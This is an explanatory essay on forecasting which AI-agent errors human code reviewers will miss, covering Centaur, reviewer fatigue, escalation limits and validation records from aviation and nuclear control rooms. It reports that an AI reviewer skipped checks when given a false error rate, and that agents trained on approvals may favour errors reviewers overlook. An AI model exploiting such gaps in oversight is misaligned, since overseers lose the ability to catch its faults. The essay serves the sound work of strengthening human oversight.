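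Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur's limits. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 news story from *Science*, his team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction-time result doesn't contradict the analysis by Binz's team, which used Centaur's uncertainty to predict people's response times without having it generate times itself. The memory result is a more serious problem for a reviewer model. A person may miss a fault in line 900 that contradicts line 10 because they have forgotten line 10, and a stand-in with near-perfect recall won't reproduce that miss.

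### Prediction, explanation and the authors' response

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur would not explain human behaviour even if it behaved like a person under such tests. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues describe it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Christian Lebiere, who led the drone search study, co-wrote that paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns against treating good predictions as evidence that a model and a person share mental mechanisms.

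A team that only wants to know which changes to send to a second reader doesn't need an explanation of why reviewers miss errors, as long as the forecasts stay accurate. Namazova and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. An explanation becomes useful when the forecasts fail, or when a manager has to choose between longer breaks and a better display.

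Binz's team had already shown one way to use Centaur to explain people's choices. In an experiment where people chose between two products using four expert ratings, the team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. According to this description, people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned the description into equations, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the equations did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The revised equations were still simple enough to understand, and their score improved from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's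 72.5.

The Centaur team does not appear to have published a formal reply to its critics. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not answered the outlet's questions about a later critique before the article was published. Orr and colleagues note that the team toned down its claim to have built the first unified model of cognition before the Centaur paper appeared in *Nature*.

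Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and tested Centaur on tasks it had not seen. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against the idea that Centaur only memorised its training experiments, but it doesn't answer Xie and Zhu, because a habit such as repeating the last choice could also carry over to new tasks.

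### Why a helpful assistant makes a poorer stand-in

The main finding of the 2026 paper is that the chatbots most people would use to play a reviewer generally predict people less well than the base models they are built from. Developers train a base model to continue text, then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems step by step or handle images. Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and the base version predicted people better in almost every pair.

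The average loss in accuracy at predicting people was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The loss was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. A model standing in for a human reviewer needs those shortcuts and biases to predict which errors the reviewer will miss.

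Adding personal details such as age, gender, nationality and education to the prompt hardly changed the accuracy of predictions about individuals (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). The transcripts already contained each person's earlier choices, which may have made these details redundant, and the details did not include job skills such as knowing a programming language. Even so, asking a chatbot to act as a tired junior programmer is a weak basis for predicting which errors a particular person of that description will miss.

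Fine-tuning a base model on reviewers' verdicts looks more promising, since Centaur shows that further training can also make a model more human-like. A team may have to use a smaller model, because Qwen's developers have not released base versions of their largest recent models.

### Does the stand-in miss the same errors?

We can't tell from Psych-101 whether a language model will overlook the same defects as the code reviewer it stands in for. Matching the average catch rate isn't enough, because a chatbot told to miss 40% of errors might miss a random 40%.

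Suppose, as an illustration, that a reviewer and three stand-ins each check the same 100 planted errors and each miss 40.

| Stand-in | Errors it and the reviewer both miss | Errors they both catch | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the reviewer | 16 | 36 | 52% | 0 |
| Similar to the reviewer | 30 | 50 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Good where the reviewer is weak | 5 | 25 | 30% | −0.46 |

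Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two such checkers would reach by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. If the team sends the 40 errors that a stand-in misses to a second reader, that reader will see 30 of the reviewer's 40 misses with the similar stand-in. With the unrelated one, the reader will see 16, the number expected from picking 40 errors at random. The third stand-in would be a poor model of the reviewer but would work very well as an additional reviewer.

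Human reviewers don't agree perfectly with each other, so the kappa between pairs of them is the natural benchmark for a stand-in. A better test is to show each error to many people, estimate how often they miss it, and compare the stand-in's predictions with those rates. Suppose 20 reviewers see every error and miss 40% on average, and the true miss rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across errors. Chance then accounts for a fifth of the variation in the observed miss rates, so even a perfect stand-in would correlate with them at only about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8). A stand-in with an observed correlation of 0.60 would correlate at about 0.67 with the true rates. At eight planted errors a day, each reviewer would need 12.5 working days to see all 100.

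A stand-in could also do well just because both people and models miss more defects in long changes. The team should therefore check that it predicts misses better than the length of the change and the type of defect do. The team should also test the stand-in on defects that were absent from its training data, because if only the reviewers are new, it could rely on memorised miss rates. The test should include matched changes without defects, because a stand-in might miss the same defects as people but raise false alarms on changes that no person would question.

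Finally, the stand-in should respond as people do when the task changes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's verdicts but not those of weaker AI models, so a weak AI judge would have been a misleading substitute for human judges.

### AI reviewers and planted wrong figures

The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) could serve as half of such a comparison. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short business briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two transposed digits. The companies had filed their accounts after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer had to look the figures up.

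The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. According to its prompt, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Checking all nine lines would therefore save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes).

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more on average as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review. Partial checking would have been useful, since in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

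Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. No errors got through when the reviewer knew the true rate. In a third version, Lijo added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of briefs.

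In the last two conditions, the reviewer missed 16 errors, all in reviews where it never looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it did look at such a line, it corrected the figure. Most failures in Dissanayake's experiment were similar, but in nine the programmer had already produced evidence of the defect. An AI reviewer that corrects an error whenever it looks at the evidence can't reproduce those nine failures. The difference may come from the tasks, because comparing two numbers is much easier than interpreting a program's output.

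Lijo warns that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model, whose prompt specified its costs, and included too few errors at low error rates to show whether a prevalence effect occurs. But the results suggest predictions to test on people. The AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company, so that the same number appeared twice in the draft, compared with 44–67% of each other kind of error. Having people check the same briefs with the same number of lookups would show whether they also catch duplicated figures most often.

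### Combining a language model with a cognitive model

A hybrid would use the language model only to estimate how visible each error is, rather than to imitate the whole reviewer. A cognitive model would represent the reviewer's attention, memory and readiness to flag errors.

The language model could give each planted error a visibility score, sᵢ, after reading the change and a description of the fault. The team would convert the scores into d′ values using its reviewers' catch rates on past planted errors:

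d′ᵢ = a + b × sᵢ.

The lapse model then gives the probability that the reviewer catches error i:

catch rate = (1 − ℓ) × Φ(d′ᵢ − k) + ℓ × g.

As before, ℓ is the lapse rate and g is the chance of flagging during a lapse. The threshold k is the reviewer's criterion, measured here from the peak of the curve for sound changes. It is the same for every error because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which fault a change contains. In the table, g is assumed to be 0 and all numbers are illustrative.

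| Defect | d′ from the language model | Morning (ℓ = 5%, k = 1.5) | Late afternoon (ℓ = 25%, k = 1.5) | More reluctant to flag (ℓ = 5%, k = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt variable | 3 | 89% | 70% | 66% |
| Refunds ignored | 2 | 66% | 52% | 29% |
| Requirement omitted | 1 | 29% | 23% | 6% |

Lapses reduce all three catch rates by about a fifth. Reluctance reduces the catch rate by a quarter for the misspelt variable, but by more than three-quarters for the omitted requirement. The forecast for each error therefore depends on whether the reviewer has become more prone to lapses or more reluctant.

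The language model could also help model the reviewer's memory. Instance-based learning needs a measure of how similar the current change is to past ones, and a language model could estimate how closely a new payment page resembles last week's failure in the database code.

A fault that is easy for a language model to see may be hard for a person, as with the contradiction between lines 10 and 900, so the scores are useful only if they predict people's catch rates. The method also assumes that someone already knows what the fault is, as with planted errors. For new, real changes, the language model would have to propose several plausible faults in each change, score each one, and average the predicted catch rates.

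It is unclear whether anyone has built such a hybrid for reviewing AI output and tested it on people. In the Centaur team's study of product choices, the language models helped build a cognitive model but were not part of the finished one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies models like Centaur to how people understand programs, which is closer to code review. But a reviewer can understand every line of a program and still not notice that a requirement is missing.

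## Fitting the model and testing its forecasts

A reviewer model with half a dozen adjustable parameters can fit almost any month of past verdicts, even if its assumptions about attention or memory are wrong. A team has to test the model on verdicts that weren't used to fit it to find out whether it can forecast misses.

### Fixing the forecast

The team should first write down exactly what the model will forecast. In the running example, this might be the probability that the assigned reviewer accepts each planted error shown in March, given only what the team knows before the review starts. The model therefore can't use the length of the review, which is logged only afterwards. The plan should also name the reviewers and working conditions, the score the team will use, and the smallest improvement that would justify using the model. It should include a second forecast for false alarms on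 sound changes.

The plan should also list the model's assumptions. *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety* (Leiden and Best, 2005) compared five models of airline pilots that NASA had commissioned. Two of the modeling teams used ACT-R, but each switched off a different part of ACT-R's memory system without mentioning it in its final report. Even someone who knew ACT-R well would have struggled to work out what either model assumed about memory.

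### Checking that the data can identify the parameters

In a parameter recovery test, the team chooses parameter values for simulated reviewers, generates their verdicts on the planned items, and fits the model to those verdicts. If the fitted values are not close to the chosen ones, the team has no reason to trust its estimates for real reviewers.

Parameter recovery can fail for the lapse model. Frequent lapses can produce the same catch rate and false alarm rate as a lower d′ and a higher criterion. More verdicts of the same kind will not separate the two explanations, but verdicts on very obvious errors will, because reviewers miss those errors almost only when they lapse, so the share missed is close to the lapse rate.

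Before planting any errors, the team can also use simulation to estimate how many obvious ones it needs. Suppose the true lapse rate is 5% and each simulated reviewer sees 20 obvious errors. In 36% of simulations the reviewer misses none, and the fitted lapse rate is 0. In another 26% the reviewer misses at least two, and the fitted rate is 10% or more. With 200 obvious errors the estimate usually falls between 2% and 8%, but planting that many takes 25 working days at eight a day.

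The same method can test whether the data will distinguish rival models. The team simulates some reviewers who lapse and others who have become reluctant to flag, fits both models to each group, and counts how often the model that generated the data fits better. This test can show that the planned data could identify the right model if one of the two were true of people, but not that either is true.

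### Fitting reviewers jointly

Most reviewers will have too few verdicts for a separate fit, and a single fit for everyone would hide the differences between them. A hierarchical model avoids both problems by assuming that each reviewer's parameters come from a shared distribution, which it estimates at the same time. For a simple catch rate, the result is close to

estimate = w × (reviewer's own rate) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = n/(n + M).

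Here n is the number of planted errors the reviewer has seen. M is m(1 − m)/τ² − 1, where m is the group average and τ is the standard deviation of true catch rates across reviewers.

Suppose the group average is 70% and τ is 10 percentage points, so M is 20. A new reviewer who catches nine of the first ten planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 77%, because ten verdicts are weak evidence of exceptional skill. If the reviewer goes on to catch 90 of 100, the estimate rises to 87%. Someone with no verdicts yet gets the group average, with a wide margin of error.

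A full hierarchical model does this for every parameter, including the lapse rate and the criterion. It should treat the planted errors as a sample too. Otherwise, it will treat 500 verdicts on the same ten errors as 500 independent pieces of evidence about errors in general, and its forecasts will be far too confident.

### Predicting new reviewers, errors and conditions

The team should hold out whole groups of verdicts, in three separate tests. A random fifth of the verdicts would make a poor test set, because the model could rely on memorised miss rates for errors that other reviewers judged in the fitting data.

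| Forecast for | What to leave out of the fitting | When the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| New reviewers | Every verdict by some reviewers | Someone joins the team |
| New error types | Every example of some kinds of error, such as omitted requirements | A new version of the agent fails in new ways |
| New working conditions | Every verdict from some conditions, such as a longer queue | A manager wants to change the work |

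Averaging the three results would be a mistake, because a model might forecast well for new reviewers but be useless for new types of error. A team that has just changed its AI agent needs to know about that weakness.

The third test is the hardest to run, because a team has to vary the working conditions first. It could randomly assign some reviewers to 150 or 250 changes a day for a few weeks, then use the model to predict the results at 300. The number of conditions matters as much as the number of verdicts, because even ten thousand verdicts at 300 changes a day provide only one test of how well the model predicts results for a longer queue.

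### Baselines

In each test, the model should compete with two simpler forecasts. One is a constant, the average miss rate in the fitting data. The other is a logistic regression, such as

ln[m/(1 − m)] = b₀ + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × hours on shift + b₃ × changes in the day's queue,

where m is the probability of a miss and the fitting data determine the b values. Difficulty might come from outside programmers' ratings, which are available even for errors no reviewer has seen.

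The regression should have the same information as the cognitive model, including a separate starting value for each reviewer. If only the cognitive model uses the reviewers' identities, it may forecast better for that reason alone.

Like other purely statistical predictors, the regression will probably be hard to beat until the work changes. If every day in the fitting data had 200 changes, the regression can't estimate b₃. A team could reasonably use the regression for daily forecasts and the cognitive model for questions about redesigning the work. If the cognitive model loses all three tests, the team should use the regression.

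### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Lower scores are better. As an illustration, suppose reviewers miss half of the planted errors 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
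| 20% for every error | 0.160 |
| 5% and 35%, the true rates | 0.1375 |
| 30% for the easy half, 60% for the hard half | 0.200 |

Perfect knowledge of the two rates improves the score by only 14%, because whether a reviewer misses a particular error still depends on chance. A team that judged a model by its raw score would therefore underrate it. The share of the possible improvement that the model achieves is more informative. For example, a model that scored 0.145 would have achieved (0.160 − 0.145)/0.0225, or two-thirds, of the possible improvement. In practice, the team has to estimate the possible improvement by showing each error to many reviewers.

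A gain this small can still be worth having. Suppose the four daily defects in the running example are split evenly between easy and hard changes. With these illustrative rates, the reviewer misses 16 of the 80 defects in 20 working days. A second reader who has time for half of the changes would see 14 of those 16 if given the hard half, and eight if given a random half. If a missed defect takes 16 hours to repair and the second reader catches everything, using the forecast to choose the changes saves 96 hours a month compared with choosing them at random.

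The third forecast in the table ranks the errors perfectly but has a worse Brier score than the constant. It would send the same changes to the second reader, but a manager who used it to estimate how many defects reach users would expect reviewers to miss 45% of them instead of 20%. The team should therefore also report how well the forecasts rank errors and whether reviewers miss, for example, about 30% of the errors with a forecast of 30%.

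A small test set can easily fail to show a real improvement. Even if the team knew the two rates exactly, it would need about 190 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of showing that its forecasts beat the constant. Collecting them would take one reviewer 24 working days at eight planted errors a day. The gap between a cognitive model and a good regression will usually be smaller, so detecting it will take more verdicts.

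### The record in aviation

Aviation researchers have built many models of pilots, but have seldom tested whether the models forecast errors. *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 17 papers that modelled pilot error. Only nine appeared to have data that could test the model, and none of them measured how closely the predicted errors matched the actual ones. One group of papers reported that its method predicted about 75% of the errors that experts expected pilots to make in a scenario nobody had flown.

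The best-known data set came from NASA. Eighteen two-person crews each made three simulated landings at Chicago's O'Hare airport in poor visibility and then taxied to the gate. They made 12 major navigation errors in 54 trials. NASA gave descriptions of the errors to the five modelling teams, and Leiden and Best report that each team explained them differently. One team's model had pilots fall back on quick rules, such as turning towards the gate, when time was short. Another had them forget or confuse the taxi instructions. Others simulated habits, interrupted procedures or pilots losing track of the aircraft's position.

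All of these mechanisms could produce wrong turns, so a model that produces them is weak evidence for any one mechanism. The modellers also had to set up the circumstances in which errors could occur, often with only crude estimates of how common they were. NASA had not asked them to predict the error rate. In their review, Wickens and colleagues also describe three problems: the rarity of errors, the variety of their causes, and projects that spent most of their money before validation began. A team modelling reviewers can plant errors to make them less rare, but the other two problems remain.

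The same five teams did better at predicting where pilots look. One ACT-R team adjusted its model on one segment of a simulated approach, where it accounted for 98% of the variation in how pilots divided their gaze among the displays. Without further adjustment, it accounted for 85%, 68% and 93% in three other combinations of segment and display. Another team's model accounted for only 31% when the crew had to switch to a parallel runway late in the approach. Leiden and Best caution that the data came from only three pilots, and that such models work better for comparing two cockpits than for deciding whether one is good enough.

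Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, came closest to a real forecast of misses. They used N-SEEV, an extension of the SEEV model of gaze, in which a simulated pilot's eyes move between displays twice a second. When an unexpected event occurs, the pilot misses it if their eyes don't reach it within 7.5 seconds. After adjusting the model on an earlier laboratory experiment, the researchers compared its predictions with pooled results from 25 flight-simulator studies of events such as another aircraft on the runway.

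| Comparison | Observed miss rates |
|---|---|
| Later surprises: inside the cockpit or outside the window | 41% or 23% |
| Events outside the window: first surprise or later one | 50% or 23% |
| First surprise outside the window: with or without a 3D display of the flight path | 55% or 33% |

The model correctly predicted the direction of all three differences. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the six observed miss rates. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within seven.

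This is a respectable result, but it should be compared with a constant baseline. The six observed rates average 37.5%, and forecasting that average for every condition would have come within 17.5 percentage points of all six rates and within seven of two. That forecast requires knowing the average in advance, but the model also benefited from these data, since the researchers kept the 7.5-second limit partly because it matched them best. With only six data points, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. This interval assumes the data points are independent, which they may not be, since the 23% figure appears twice.

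The model's largest failure was on complete surprises. It predicted that pilots would miss first surprises outside the window about 10 percentage points more often than later ones, but the observed difference was 27 points. Wickens and colleagues suggest that people may treat an event they have never considered as different in kind from one that is merely unlikely. More of the studies of first surprises also used the distracting 3D display, which may explain part of the gap. A reviewer model could similarly underestimate how much more often people miss the first defect of a new type than later ones.

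### The record in nuclear control rooms

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant estimate how often operators will fail at each critical action. They use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods that combine a description of the task with factors such as time pressure, stress and the quality of the procedures. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tested the predictions of 13 teams of analysts against the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator in Halden, Norway.

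Each crew handled two kinds of accident, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in an easy and a complicated version. The analysts estimated the probability of failure for 15 actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions. The group that assessed the predictions saw the crews' results only after finishing its review.

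The table gives four estimates that one team made using a method called ASEP. The method's developer says its estimates generally err on the side of caution.

| Action | Crews that failed | Predicted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce pressure after a tube rupture, easy version | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
| Reduce pressure after a tube rupture, complicated version | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
| One of the hardest actions in the tube-rupture scenarios | All | 2.5% |
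| An action in the loss-of-water scenarios | None | 31% |

Across the 13 teams, many estimates were too low for the hardest actions. Many analyses also ranked the actions in the wrong order, especially in the tube-rupture scenarios, and some gave similar probabilities to actions of very different difficulty. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. Ranking should have been easier than predicting exact probabilities, so no one should rely on a reviewer model to rank changes until tests show that it can.

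Much of the optimism came from some analysts' assumption that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they had opened the right emergency procedure. In the complicated tube rupture, some radiation readings failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged generator in time. Another team using ASEP had left out diagnosis and predicted a 2% chance of failure. The equivalent mistake in code review would be to model whether the reviewer reads the faulty line, but not whether they understand it.

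Analysts also tended to assume that a crew that failed once would probably fail again. In the loss-of-water scenarios, some crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the steam generators drying out, but every one of those crews started it before the reactor core was damaged. The NRC concludes that forecasts should allow for new information that helps people recover. Although the crews followed the same procedures, they also varied more than the analysts expected.

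The study provides much stronger evidence about hard actions than easy ones. For example, all 14 crews isolated the generator in the easy version, but the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 19%, so the data can't confirm a prediction of one failure in a thousand.

One team's predictions for tube ruptures mostly matched the crews' performance poorly. After receiving the results, the team adjusted its estimates to the Halden crews, and its predictions for the loss of water matched very closely. This suggests that local data help, though it doesn't show how the adjusted method would perform with crews elsewhere. The first study also left open how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had several teams apply the same method, and used a training simulator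 at an American plant.

### How validation expires

When a reviewer model passes its tests, the result applies to the AI agent, errors and reviewers at the time of testing, all of which can change within months.

When the agent improves, errors become rarer and reviewers may raise their criterion. Suppose prevalence in the running example falls from 2% to 0.5%. The formula for a reviewer who maximises accuracy, with a d′ of 2, then gives a catch rate of 5%, down from 17%. A forecast based on the old miss rate would therefore overestimate the reviewer's catch rate, even though missed defects would fall from 3.3 a day to just under one (all figures are illustrative).

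The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. If reviewers catch 89% of misspelt variables and 29% of omitted requirements, they catch 59% of an even mixture. If nine in ten of the new agent's errors are omitted requirements and the rest are misspelt variables, the catch rate drops to 35%, although the reviewers are as good at catching each type as before. A model with a separate estimate for each type needs only the new proportions, unless the agent makes an unfamiliar type of error, which requires new verdicts. Developers who train an agent on reviewers' approvals may also unintentionally favour the kinds of error that reviewers overlook. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurements whenever anyone changes the model, its vendor or its fine-tuning.

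Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents no longer practise the reasoning and domain skills that supervision requires. They cite early studies and users' own accounts of fading skills, and consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't estimate how fast a reviewer's d′ might fall.

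A team can measure that rate itself. Ghanem suggests regularly testing how many seeded faults reviewers catch without AI help, and rotating the test items. But a lower score might then mean only that the new items are harder. To avoid this, the team could prepare two sets of faults, give half of the reviewers set A in January and set B in July, and reverse the order for the rest. If scores fall in both groups, the reviewers have changed. If scores hold steady while reviewers miss more of the agent's recent errors, the errors have probably changed.

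### Signs in the review log

Planted errors show a decline directly but slowly. Review logs are available every day and can help identify when to look more closely. Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs that a reviewer's attention may be fading, though each could also have a harmless explanation.

| Change in the log | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers read less of each change | Reviewers have become faster |
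| Complex changes take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers skim everything | Better tests now settle the difficult questions |
| Reviewers overrule the agent less often | Reviewers defer to the agent | The agent makes fewer errors |
| Reviewers request less evidence when stakes are high | Reviewers have stopped investigating | The evidence is already on the screen |

When defects are rare, reviewers can miss more of them without noticeably changing their approval rate. Suppose the average review in the running example shortens from 2.4 minutes to 1.8. If reading exposes a fault at a rate of 0.2 per minute, the miss rate rises from 62% to 70%, but the reviewer approves only 0.3 more changes a day (illustrative figures). That increase would be hard to notice among nearly 200 approvals, whereas the 25% fall in review time would be easy to see.

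A team that has measured the agent's error rate can get more from the number of flags. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is wrong. Since reviewers can't catch more faults than they flag,

catch rate ≤ (share of changes flagged)/(prevalence).

At 2% prevalence, a week of 1,000 changes contains about 20 defects, so a reviewer who flags five changes that week catches at most about a quarter of them.

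When these signs appear, the team should plant a new set of errors and use the results to decide whether to refit the model. Suppose the model forecasts a 5% miss rate for 40 new planted errors and 35% for another 40. That makes 16 expected misses, and if the forecasts are still accurate, 23 or more will occur only about 3% of the time. A result that high is a good reason to refit the model and repeat the tests on later verdicts. A team that ran this check every two weeks would still get nearly one false alarm a year.

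A single missed error is much weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. But if a reviewer normally misses 20% of planted errors and sees eight a day, a rule that required a break after any miss would send them on one on 83% of days.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change what the log records without reviewing any better. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave the page open. Review time would then stop being a useful warning, and any model that used it would need refitting.

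## Designing review work with the model

To decide whether a reviewer should see a particular change, a team can weigh what the review is likely to save against what it costs:

gain = p × h × (cost of a miss) − (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm) − (cost of the reviewer's time).

Here p is the probability that the change is faulty, h is the chance that the reviewer flags it if it is faulty, and f is the chance that they flag it if it is sound. A risk score supplies only p, and the reviewer model supplies h and f.

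Suppose one change has a 10% chance of omitting a requirement, and another has a 4% chance of containing a misspelt variable. If the reviewer catches 29% of omitted requirements and 89% of misspelt variables, reviewing the first change catches a defect 2.9% of the time and reviewing the second 3.6%. If both defects are equally harmful, the reviewer's time is better spent on the second change, even though it is less likely to contain a defect. The first change needs a different check, such as a test written from the specification.

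The formula treats each review separately, but all the reviews draw on the same person's time and attention.

### How many changes to send

People who have to approve too much may stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports on coding agents and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

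In the running example, imagine that a program ranks the day's 200 changes by risk, and that the n riskiest contain a share 1 − e^(−n/30) of the defects. A reviewer who has to check n changes catches a share 0.9e^(−n/100) of the defects in them. The share of all defects caught is the product of the two, and it peaks at

n = 30 × ln(1 + 100/30) ≈ 44.

Those 44 changes contain 77% of the defects, and the reviewer catches 58% of these, or about 45% of all defects. A reviewer who checks all 200 changes catches only about 12%. The best number of changes to check depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as that number grows. All figures are illustrative.

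| Catch rate when reviewing n changes | Best number to review | Defects caught at that number | Defects caught when reviewing all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9e^(−n/100) | 44 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.9e^(−n/200) | 61 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.9e^(−n/400) | 80 | 69% | 55% |
| Always 0.9 | 200 | 90% | 90% |

If reviewers tire four times more slowly, the best number to review less than doubles, but the penalty for reviewing everything falls from more than 30 percentage points to 14. A team that is unsure how fast its reviewers tire therefore risks less by choosing 60 or 80 than 200.

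Limiting the number of changes reviewed can help even if the reviewer never tires. In the earlier model of search, reading exposes a defect at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so a reviewer who divides eight hours equally among n changes catches a defect in any one of them with probability 1 − e^(−96/n). With the same risk ranking, reviewing the 54 riskiest changes works best and catches 69% of all defects, compared with 38% for reviewing all 200 changes.

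The quality of the ranking matters at least as much. If the ranking is no better than chance, the top n changes contain only n/200 of the defects. With the fastest fatigue in the table, the reviewer then catches at most 17% of the defects, by checking 100 changes. The team should keep sending reviewers a few randomly chosen low-risk changes, because otherwise it won't notice when the ranking stops working.

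The limit also has to apply to incoming work, or a queue will build up. Yu and colleagues followed GitHub reviewers whose median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their early reviews of agents' code to 13.5 hours in their late ones. A growing backlog is one possible reason.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Emre Turan, an independent researcher, applied this reasoning to coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program called a guard gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ escalations is

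r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach their capacity, C. Each escalation beyond C lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20% after 40 escalations. A low escalation threshold sends dangerous actions to an exhausted reviewer, and a high one lets them run without review.

Turan tested the model on 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases, such as disguised commands to delete files and harmless commands that looked alarming. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

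| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. As Turan says, this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. With a perfect and tireless reviewer, escalating everything would let nothing through.

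No people took part as reviewers. A language model played the three reviewers who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, and the equation's slope and floor are assumptions. The percentages are probably too low, because real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The computational model gives a reason to test a limit on escalations, but a team would have to measure its own reviewers' performance to know where to set it.

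Other researchers have built fatigue into "learning to defer", in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. In Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base)/(1 + e^(k(ρ − m))),

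where ρ is the number of cases the expert has handled, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. The program takes ρ into account and keeps the expert's workload within a budget. It outperformed methods that assume constant ability on four sets of images. But the simulated decline was severe. In one set, the expert's accuracy fell from a peak of 80–100% towards 40–50% in sessions of 200 images.

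*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates an expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right, without assuming that reliability follows a particular curve. In real image-labelling data, nine people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, and some of the paper's simulated experts follow curves taken from real labellers. The method outperformed standard learning to defer, and it could also recognise a reviewer who recovers after lunch. In code review, though, it would have few recent answers to work from, because a team that plants eight errors a day gets about one informative verdict an hour.

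*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval systems and identifies screening that adapts to risk as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. The survey found no product that used it.

### What to show first

In the illustration with 44 changes, each extra change lowers the catch rate on all the others, as would happen if the reviewer rushed all day to finish. Fatigue may instead depend only on the work already done, as in Turan's equation. If the catch rate on the nth change of the day is 0.9e^(−n/100), the order of review matters a lot.

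| Order (illustrative) | Defects caught, 44 riskiest changes | Defects caught, all 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest first | 59% | 69% |
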